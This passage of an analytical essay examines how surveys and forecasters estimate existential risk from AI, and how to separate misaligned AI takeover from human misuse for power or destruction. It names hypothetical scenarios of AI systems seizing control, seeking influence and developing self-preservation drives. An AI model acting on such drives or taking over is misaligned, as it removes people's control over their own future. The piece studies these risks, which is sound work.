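| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible ruin within ten years of powerful AI | Among deaths for reasons other than takeover | None; 9% also covers wars and other disasters without AI misuse |
| Commenter replying to Christiano, 2023 | Existentially bad outcomes, no stated time span | With all other misuse | None; 10% for misuse, or about 7 points of the 31% total |
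| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 2023 | Existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | Among catastrophes other than loss of control | None; 6.0% also covers seizures of power |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", no stated time span | Not stated | None; the total is 25% |
| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, 2026 | Elimination of humanity or permanent loss of its potential, no fixed date | Mixed with partly misaligned AI and abhorrent regimes | None; the mixed group is 24% |
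| *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, 2026 | Doom from AI, built up from 11 claims | Possibly under the claim about peace after alignment | None; the total is 17.42% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Apparently not what the figure is about | None; the total is over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Excluded | None; the total is about 10% |

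## Reading surveys and forecasting tournaments

Survey respondents usually give only a number, whereas someone who publishes an estimate can explain what it includes, as Christiano did when readers asked. If the organisers of a survey asked about extinction from any cause, nobody can later work out how much of the average answer concerned engineered plagues, so readers need to check the wording of the question before they look at the result.

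### One number for every cause

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together leaders and researchers who work on existential risk, most of them concerned with AI. The organisers surveyed attendees that February, and 59 let them publish their answers. The main question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

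The question doesn't mention AI, so an asteroid strike would count, as would a plague that someone made with 2019 technology. Most of the 25% presumably reflects concern about AI, given who answered, but that is a guess.

It also combines two very different outcomes, extinction and disempowerment, in one number. The cult's pandemic would count if it killed everyone. If it left scattered survivors who never rebuilt, it would be neither extinction nor obviously disempowerment, since nobody would have taken power from them. A permanent dictatorship is just as hard to classify, because nearly everyone would lose their say over the future but a human would still be in charge.

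Respondents' comments show that they read the question differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and attributed most of their probability to the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A third counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived it.

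The organisers separated misaligned AI takeover from AI-enabled human takeover only when they asked whether each should get more or fewer resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards giving misaligned takeover more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards giving misaligned takeover fewer.

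These scores aren't probabilities. Someone can think misaligned takeover is far more likely than human takeover and still want the next dollar spent on preventing human takeover, because fewer people work on it. One respondent used this kind of reasoning to give AI-enabled bioterrorism a low priority, thinking that national security agencies would probably handle it in the near term, whereas authoritarian rule was more likely to come from those agencies. This applies a mild version of the defender argument to destruction, but without any evidence about how well the agencies would do.

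The survey also drew criticism for its choice of respondents. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on human takeover, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the people behind the survey accepted the point about selection and agreed that some attendees had answered after reading the memos, but said that attendees' own votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention and that many people had probably answered before reading any.

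Other commenters added that anyone who doubts the dangers of AI is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety, and that some schools of thought, such as the campaign for a pause in AI development, might be poorly represented. An attendee thought about half the groups on one commenter's list had attended in decent numbers.

Priming is mostly a problem for the +0.78, since the memos were about priorities, but selection affects all the results. The 25% is a good record of what one community believed in early 2026, but it doesn't measure the risk, and taking some share of it as the risk of destruction would be even less justified.

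In the discussion below the results, one commenter put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and called it the main reason to expect huge numbers of deaths in that time. The commenter therefore considers misuse for destruction the smaller danger, which no answer to the survey's main question could have shown.

### Surveys of AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research group, avoids some of this selection by surveying people who publish AI research, whether or not they worry about AI. In autumn 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers. According to Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, their mean estimate was about 14% for the probability that future advances in AI could lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. AI Impacts says the median researcher in a large survey it ran gave extinction a 5–10%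 chance, depending on the question.

Unlike the Summit's question, this one is about AI, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways AI might do the damage. One researcher may be thinking of a superintelligence that turns against its makers, another of a terrorist using a chatbot, and a third of both.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Field also emailed a smaller survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. More than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and neither statement specified a cause.

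Field's respondents fell into two camps. One expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, which people could always turn off, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first camp's view is a reason to worry less about misaligned takeover, since an AI with no goals won't seize anything, but not about misuse, since a doomsday cult would want an obedient tool. Someone in that camp could consistently be very worried about misuse, but couldn't have expressed this through any of Field's nine statements about AI.

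### Five scenarios and a box for the rest

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to divide the risk by cause. In August 2020 they contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. (This seems to be the survey Martin based a classification of misuse on, though it took place in 2020, not 2019.) They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability that each scenario was the one that had happened.

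| Option | What it covered | Where it belongs when sorted by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misaligned takeover |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause extinction or leave humans with no influence | Misaligned takeover |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence | Misaligned takeover |
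| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, that would not have been an existential catastrophe otherwise | Destruction, seizing power, or no misuse at all |
| Misuse | "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors", except in a war that AI brought about | Destruction or seizing power |
| Other | Anything else | Any of them |

The five named scenarios received similar probabilities, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. "Other" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

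The medians for war and misuse can't be added to conclude that people cause 20% to 25% of AI catastrophes, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the sums. In the same survey, the three takeover scenarios had medians of at most 12.5% each, which add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett first added up each respondent's answers for the three scenarios, the median total was 50%. A combined figure for war and misuse would require the same calculation.

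A pandemic that a cult caused with AI's help belongs under Misuse. One that an army caused in a war belongs under War if the war would not have happened without AI. If the war would have happened anyway, and AI only made it possible to design the pathogen, the pandemic fits both options, because the Misuse option excludes only wars that AI brought about. An accidental leak from a state weapons laboratory fits neither very well, so some respondents might have put it under "other". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged the overlap between scenarios as one of several limitations in the survey's design.

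Even where the Misuse option clearly covers a plague, it also covers dictatorships. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander explains the scenarios to general readers of Astral Codex Ten and gives three examples of misuse, only the first of which ends in destruction: terrorists use AI to invent a bioweapon and destroy the world, a dictatorship uses it to crush dissent forever, and billionaires use it to become a permanent oligarchy.

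War is also hard to classify as AI misuse. One of Alexander's examples is a country that attacks first because it expects a rival to exploit a lead in AI. Such an attack could end in nuclear war without anyone having used AI to do harm.

Suppose two respondents both gave 15% to War and 15% to Misuse. The first thinks four-fifths of such wars and half of such misuse would end in destruction through misuse. The second thinks only two-fifths of the wars would, and only a fifth of the misuse, because dictatorship is the bigger worry. The first respondent therefore puts destruction through misuse at 19.5% of all AI catastrophes, and the second puts it at 9%. These shares are invented, but a reader of the survey's results could not tell two such respondents apart.

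The definition of an AI catastrophe was also broad, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter noticed that this included a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. By the same logic, a plague that AI did not help cause could count. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had meant to include them but agreed that they should have made this clear.

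The researchers also disagreed about the size of the risk they were asked to divide up. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying that 10% by the mean share for Misuse gives a combined chance of between 1.5% and 1.8% for both kinds of misuse. This figure is crude because it assumes that pessimists and optimists divide up the risk in the same way.

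People also tended to worry about the scenarios closest to their own work. Alexander estimated from the graphs that government and policy specialists gave war and misuse about 15%, while others gave them about 10%. A survey with more policy specialists would therefore have made human-caused disasters look more likely. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank highest anyway, reasoning that people could use AI to kill everyone before the stranger scenarios had time to happen.

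This objection matters for any survey that asks which catastrophe came first. If respondents think misuse becomes possible years before takeover, a rise in the risk of misuse lowers the share left for takeover, even if AI systems are no safer. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought some of them might have done so because they now expected something else to happen first.

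### Separate questions in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions about AI and engineered pathogens, so it seems a good place to look for an estimate of the risk of destructive AI misuse. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid bonuses for persuading others. They also paid bonuses for correctly predicting other participants' answers, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

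Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

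AI experts were much more worried about AI. Their medians were 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

An AI-assisted pandemic could plausibly belong in either of the first two rows. The AI question was whether AI would "cause" the deaths, and the pathogen question covered genetically engineered pathogens regardless of who or what engineered them. Neither Hadshar's summary nor Williams's summary on biological risks gives a rule for classifying a pandemic that people created with AI's help. The tournament's 754-page full report has the detailed criteria for each question, so it is the place to check before adding the two rows together.

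Participants' written reasons suggest that some counted destructive misuse under AI. One team listed the use of fairly narrow AI systems by people in areas that were already dangerous, including war, nuclear material and pathogens. Many forecasters on another team cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose, which sounds more like misaligned takeover or a malfunction.

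If forecasters counted AI-assisted pandemics in both rows, adding 2.13% and 0.8% would count them twice. The combined risk must be at least the larger figure and at most the sum, so it lies between 2.13% and 2.93%, and double counting can't make much difference for the superforecasters. Their estimates for the five separate causes add up to about 8%, less than the 9.05% they gave for any cause. That is mild evidence against extensive double counting, though medians needn't add up and the list leaves out some causes.

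The more serious possibility is that some forecasters left AI-assisted plagues out of both rows, omitting them from the AI row because people would be responsible and from the pathogen row because they thought of them as an AI problem. Williams raises something similar. Biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a much higher overall risk than superforecasters did, but the two groups' answers were fairly close when the organisers asked about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks by states or other groups. The experts may not have reconciled their answers, or they may have had in mind a route missing from the list, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself.

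Those routes include the cult's attack. The organisers asked about biological attacks by non-state actors that kill at least 1,000 or at least 100,000 people, and defined a non-state actor as any person, group or organisation not officially tied to a government. These questions come closest to isolating misuse for destruction by small groups. But they cover attacks with and without AI's help, and their thresholds are far too low to show how many forecasters expected an attack to threaten humanity.

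### Seven biorisk experts

The organisers worried that discussing deadly pathogens might produce dangerous information, so they kept the questions about pandemic catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament and asked them in short surveys before and after it. Participants gave no reasons for their answers, and nobody challenged them. The pathogen figures are therefore closer to private opinions than the AI figures, which came out of months of argument.

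Only 14 biorisk experts took the first of these surveys and seven took the last. The widely quoted 1% median for extinction from engineered pathogens comes from those seven. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so one or two people changing their minds could have moved it a long way. More than half of the original 14 were graduate students. The organisers also recruited partly through existential-risk organisations, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of biorisk experts.

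Selection affected the other experts too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it, about 42% of experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might make them more willing to accept arguments for high risks.

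Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from a person's general outlook rather than their knowledge of AI or biology. This makes it risky to combine one group's AI figure with another group's pathogen figure. For example, subtracting a superforecaster's 0.8% from an AI expert's 12% would give an estimate that neither of them holds.

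Estimates also depend on the format of the answer. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect surprised the team, which expected a smaller one among tournament participants. That seems likely, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But nobody had tested the effect on them, and people find small probabilities like 0.01% hardest to judge.

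### What happened to the forecasts

Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

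The evidence doesn't show that the experts were right about AI risk too. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. They were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, and simple rules such as assuming that the current trend would continue did at least as well as the typical forecaster.

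The mistakes about AI still make the old risk figures hard to use. A forecaster who in 2022 expected AI to be much weaker today than it is probably based their estimate for AI-assisted pandemics on the same expectation. In a follow-up, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in their earlier answers.

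Some of the increase may come from a change in wording, however. The earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up was about the chance of human extinction in a world with advanced AI, with no cause given. An engineered plague would clearly count under the second wording but only arguably under the first.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides remained about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

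The two groups agreed much more about a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their estimates were closer because the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. A plague that killed a billion people might count, even if humanity fully recovered, and so might a miserable dictatorship.

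The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk is the tournament's closest successor on pathogens, and its wording isolates AI-assisted epidemics much better. In its review of the tournament's accuracy, the institute also announced a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly. Repeated forecasts should reveal sooner when expectations about AI have gone out of date, but they won't divide the risk by outcome unless someone asks the panel to do so.

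Forecasting websites update continuously, but their questions have similar wording problems. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, lbiii (2024) asked Metaculus users about the tournament's extinction threshold, and 76 forecasters gave it a 2% chance. The same page lists a 27% forecast for a related question, whether an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" will be to blame if a global catastrophe occurs. The 2023 contest essay used 46% for this, so its total would now be a good deal lower. The question may not cover misuse, because an AI that helps a cult as instructed hasn't obviously failed in the sense most people would understand.

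### Trying three cases on each question

Readers can quickly find out what a survey result includes by testing the question against a few specific events. In the table, a cult causes both plagues with AI's help, and the dictator rules the whole world through obedient AI without killing many people.

| Question | A plague kills everyone | A plague leaves a million survivors who never rebuild | A dictator rules permanently |
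|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Counts if AI's help is enough | Unclear | Unclear |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, Misuse option | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Tournament, extinction from AI | Depends on who or what "caused" it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Tournament, catastrophe from engineered pathogens | Counts | Counts if the deaths come within five years | Doesn't count |

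None of the five gives a separate figure for AI misuse that ends in destruction. The last comes closest in one respect, because it excludes dictators, but it includes plagues that humanity would recover from and plagues that didn't involve AI.

The same method works for a survey that hasn't been published yet. Four checks catch most of the problems:

1. Look for merged causes. The word "or" in a question is a warning, and so is a question that names an outcome but no cause. If takeover, dictatorship and plague share one number, respondents' comments may suggest how they divided it, but no calculation can recover the shares.
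2. Look for double counting. Put an AI-assisted pandemic through every option and see whether it fits more than one. If it does, don't simply add the figures.
3. Look for omissions. Scattered survivors, accidental leaks and wars that would have happened anyway are the cases most likely to fall between options. A small figure for "misuse" may mean that respondents put these cases elsewhere, and a large figure for "other" may be where they went.
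4. Find out who answered, and when. That includes how the organisers recruited people, how many dropped out, what they had just been reading, and how many were in the subgroup behind the figure. It also includes what AI could do at the time.

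## Recounting an estimate with the two outcomes kept apart

A reader who knows what a published estimate includes can recount it with seizing power and destruction in separate columns. The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is supplying assumptions wherever the author left a category undivided, so it helps to work in a fixed order and write each assumption down:

1. List the estimate's categories, along with the outcome, period and conditions that apply to each.
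2. Assign each category to misaligned takeover, misuse for seizing power, misuse for destruction, or "other". If a category is mixed, split it in at least two plausible ways.
3. Apply a discount for capable defenders only to the outcomes where that argument holds, and check whether the author has already allowed for defence.
4. Convert deaths into permanent loss. Multiply any figure for mass death by the chance that nobody survives or that the survivors never recover.
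5. Remove the overlap with pandemics that would have happened without AI.
6. Report a range, and say which assumption changes it most.

An author's risk categories may overlap, so the probabilities assigned to them don't always add up to the total risk. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes misuse, misalignment and concentration of power as "non-mutually-exclusive" families of scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category, and notes that misuse can lead to misalignment. For example, terrorists might steal a model to make a weapon and then lose control of the model. Sorting scenarios by who holds lasting control at the end puts this one in a single category.

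A total for all existential risk should count each pandemic once, under any heading. An estimate of AI's contribution should include only the increase in pandemic risk that AI causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives experts' median annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic as 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test. AI would then account for 1.2 of the 1.5 points, or 80%. Parry and colleagues' forecasters raised their estimate from 0.3% to 0.7% if AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory, which makes AI's share 57%. Both shares may be slightly too low, because the forecasters presumably included some help from AI in the 0.3%.

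### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't allowed for capable defenders puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI misuse at 6%, with 4 percentage points for seizing power and 2 for destruction. A reader who trusts the defender argument wants to apply a 75% discount.

| Discount | Seizing power | Destruction | All misuse | Destruction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 6% | One third |
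| 75% on everything | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | One third |
| 75% on seizing power only | 1% | 2% | 3% | Two thirds |
| 75% on seizing power, 25% on destruction | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 60% |

The second row is mistaken because the defender argument is about who wins a contest for influence, which alone can't justify cutting the figure for destruction. Without that cut, the total doubles and destruction becomes the larger part of the risk.

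The last row is for readers who think prevention partly works. In this example, destruction remains the larger danger unless they discount it by more than half.

Any discount on the risk of destruction needs its own evidence, and a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute provides a little. In one of its scenarios, a set of safeguards cut the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. A reader who thought there was a one in three chance of the world adopting all the safeguards, and no benefit otherwise, would get a discount of about 23%. However, the same safeguards might work better or worse against the rare attacker who could threaten civilisation.

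So far, the 2% has meant permanent destruction. If the forecaster had instead meant that most people die, the reader would need to convert deaths into permanent loss. Suppose one such disaster in five is permanent, and AI is responsible for 80% of the risk. The 1.5% in the last row becomes 0.3% after the first adjustment and 0.24% after the second. The estimate for seizing power stays at 1%, so destruction is about a fifth of the total. The assumption about how often humanity recovers can therefore matter more than the discount for defenders.

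### Christiano's 46%

Christiano's 46% probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future consists of 22 percentage points for AI takeover, 9 for most humans dying for other reasons, and 15 for other failures. The 22 points clearly belong under misaligned takeover, but classifying the other two figures requires new assumptions.

The 9 points combine terrorism with war, and a war can kill most people without anyone misusing AI. Suppose misuse for destruction accounts for a third or two-thirds of them, which is 3 or 6 points. Christiano counted all 9 points as extinction, as does the high reading below. The low reading treats only a tenth of these disasters as permanent.

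A tenth is a guess, but the 2022 forecasting tournament gives it some support. By Hadshar's figures, superforecasters thought extinction from engineered pathogens was only about 1% as likely as a catastrophe from them, and for nuclear weapons the figure was about 2%. The permanent share should be higher than that under Christiano's definition, because his threshold for deaths is five times the tournament's and an outcome in which survivors never recover would also count as permanent.

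The 15 points cover more than permanent dystopias, so the table gives seizing power either a fifth of them or three-fifths.

| Outcome | Low reading for misuse | High reading for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 22 | 22 |
| Misuse for seizing power | 3 | 9 |
| Misuse for destruction | 0.3 | 6 |
| Other permanent loss | 12.6 | 9 |
| Total | 37.9 | 46 |

The total is lower in the first column because 8.1 of the 9 points assigned to mass death are for cases where humanity recovers. The two columns use different assumptions, so their totals aren't the ends of a confidence interval.

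Combining the low figure for one kind of misuse with the high figure for the other is also possible, and gives destruction a share of all misuse between 3% (0.3 points against 9) and two-thirds (6 against 3). We therefore can't tell from Christiano's published numbers which kind he considered more likely.

The table doesn't include a discount for defenders. Christiano told a reader that his estimates already allowed for people doing their best to prevent AI risk. He thought takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50% likely, instead of 15%, if nobody tried to prevent it. He gave no such comparison for the 9 points or the 15 points. Someone who thinks he gave defenders too little credit could cut the figures for seizing power by 75%, to between 0.75 and 2.25 points, and leave the figures for destruction unchanged.

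Others have found similar gaps in these numbers. In *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, Young (2023) presents two attempts to chart them and warns that the flows in one diagram are guesses that might be wrong. A commenter there doubted that even an immortal dictator's rule would have to be irreversible, since the dictator might become kinder over thousands of years. That seems a weak hope to rely on, but the logic is right. A tyranny that ends and leaves humanity's potential intact should be left out of the count, just as a plague should be if the survivors rebuild.

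### Alexander's 24 mixed points

Alexander gives a 20% chance that AI eliminates humanity. If it doesn't, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss, which adds 24 percentage points overall. But the p(doom) he gives in *My AI Opinions* is 20%, which leaves out those other losses, so a recount that starts from that figure will miss all the misuse he had in mind.

He doesn't divide the 24 points, so both splits below are invented.

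| Part of the 24 points | Column it belongs in | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly misaligned AI | Misaligned takeover | 16 | 6 |
| Regime with abhorrent values | Misuse for seizing power | 4 | 8 |
| Bioweapon that kills everyone | Misuse for destruction | 1 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | Other | 3 | 5 |

The first split relies on Alexander's reasons for optimism about coups, dictators and bioweapons.

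The second split uses figures from another part of the essay, where he considers a 30-year pause in AI development. He gives what he calls "fake numbers" for the chance that humanity destroys itself during the pause: 5% from bioweapons, 5% from nuclear weapons and 5% from social decline. The second split keeps the figures for bioweapons and nuclear weapons and divides the other 14 points between bad regimes and misaligned AI. The figures are a poor fit because they cover 30 years, while in the scenario he considers most likely, the point of no return arrives in about 15. At the same annual rate, bioweapons would get only about 2.5 points, though advanced AI might make each of those years more dangerous.

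Nuclear war goes under "other" because Alexander imagines countries that are losing the AI race attacking those about to win it, which doesn't require anyone to misuse AI. If AI planned or carried out the attack, some of those points would move to misuse for destruction.

Adding the 20 points for elimination brings misaligned takeover to 36 points in the first split and 26 in the second. All misuse comes to 5 points in the first and 13 in the second, and destruction to 1 and 5. The total is 44% either way, so someone who knew only the total couldn't tell whether Alexander puts the risk from a bioweapon at 1% or 5%.

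These figures need no conversion from deaths to permanent loss, because Alexander defined the whole group as permanent. The 75% discount should not apply to all 24 points, because 16 of them in the first split come from AI that pursues its own goals, and the defender argument assumes that defenders have AI they can trust. The discount could apply to the 4 or 8 points for bad regimes. However, Alexander already expects the public to have many chances to discover and prevent a government coup, so a reader who wants a further discount would need to identify defences he overlooked.

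### How mistakes show up in the numbers

If a reader has applied a single discount to all misuse, destruction's share of the total will not have changed. In the invented example, it is a third before and after the discount. The same discount could be right for both outcomes by coincidence, but then the reader should be able to give separate evidence for each.

An event that fits two categories can be counted twice, and the error is hard to see in the finished total. Suppose a reader adds 2% for AI-assisted plagues to Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and gets about 5.3%. Both figures would include a virus that a cult designed with AI's help.

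Alexander's essay shows how easily this could happen. A bioweapon released on the way to superintelligence counts toward his 24 points, but he treats one released during a pause as a separate risk to compare with his "p(doom) from AI". Adding his figures for the pause to his 44% would combine risks from a future in which AI development continues with risks from one in which it stops.

A zero in a recount is suspicious unless the author gave that figure. Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI that seeks power, so the entry for misuse should be "not estimated". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same rule to its formula, which adds the existential risk that comes through a catastrophe to the existential risk that comes without one. An omitted term isn't zero unless the analyst explicitly assumes it is.

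*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* gives a good reason to doubt that Ord left out AI misuse because he considered it negligible. His table includes a hazard with odds of only 1 in a billion, so he was willing to list very small risks, and he probably thought AI misuse was more likely than that. Anyone who adds an estimate for AI misuse should label it as their own.

Someone who treats mass death as extinction gives the same probability to mass death and permanent loss. How much this overstates the risk of extinction depends on the cause. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament's median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and 6% of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Using the catastrophe figure for extinction would overstate the risk about threefold for the experts and ninefold for the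 superforecasters. The overstatement would be far greater for engineered pathogens, so it can be especially large for misuse that ends in destruction.

Estimates from different sources also can't be combined to find the chance that mass death leads to extinction. Williams lists six estimates of extreme biological risk, which range from 0.01% to 3.3% and use several definitions of the outcome. A 2021 Metaculus forecast gives a 0.17% chance that the population falls by more than 95%, while the tournament's biorisk experts give a 1.01% chance of extinction. Extinction should be less likely, since it would also reduce the population by more than 95%, yet its estimate is about six times as high. Dividing the extinction estimate by the other would give a 594% chance that the larger disaster follows from the smaller, so both estimates have to come from the same forecasters.
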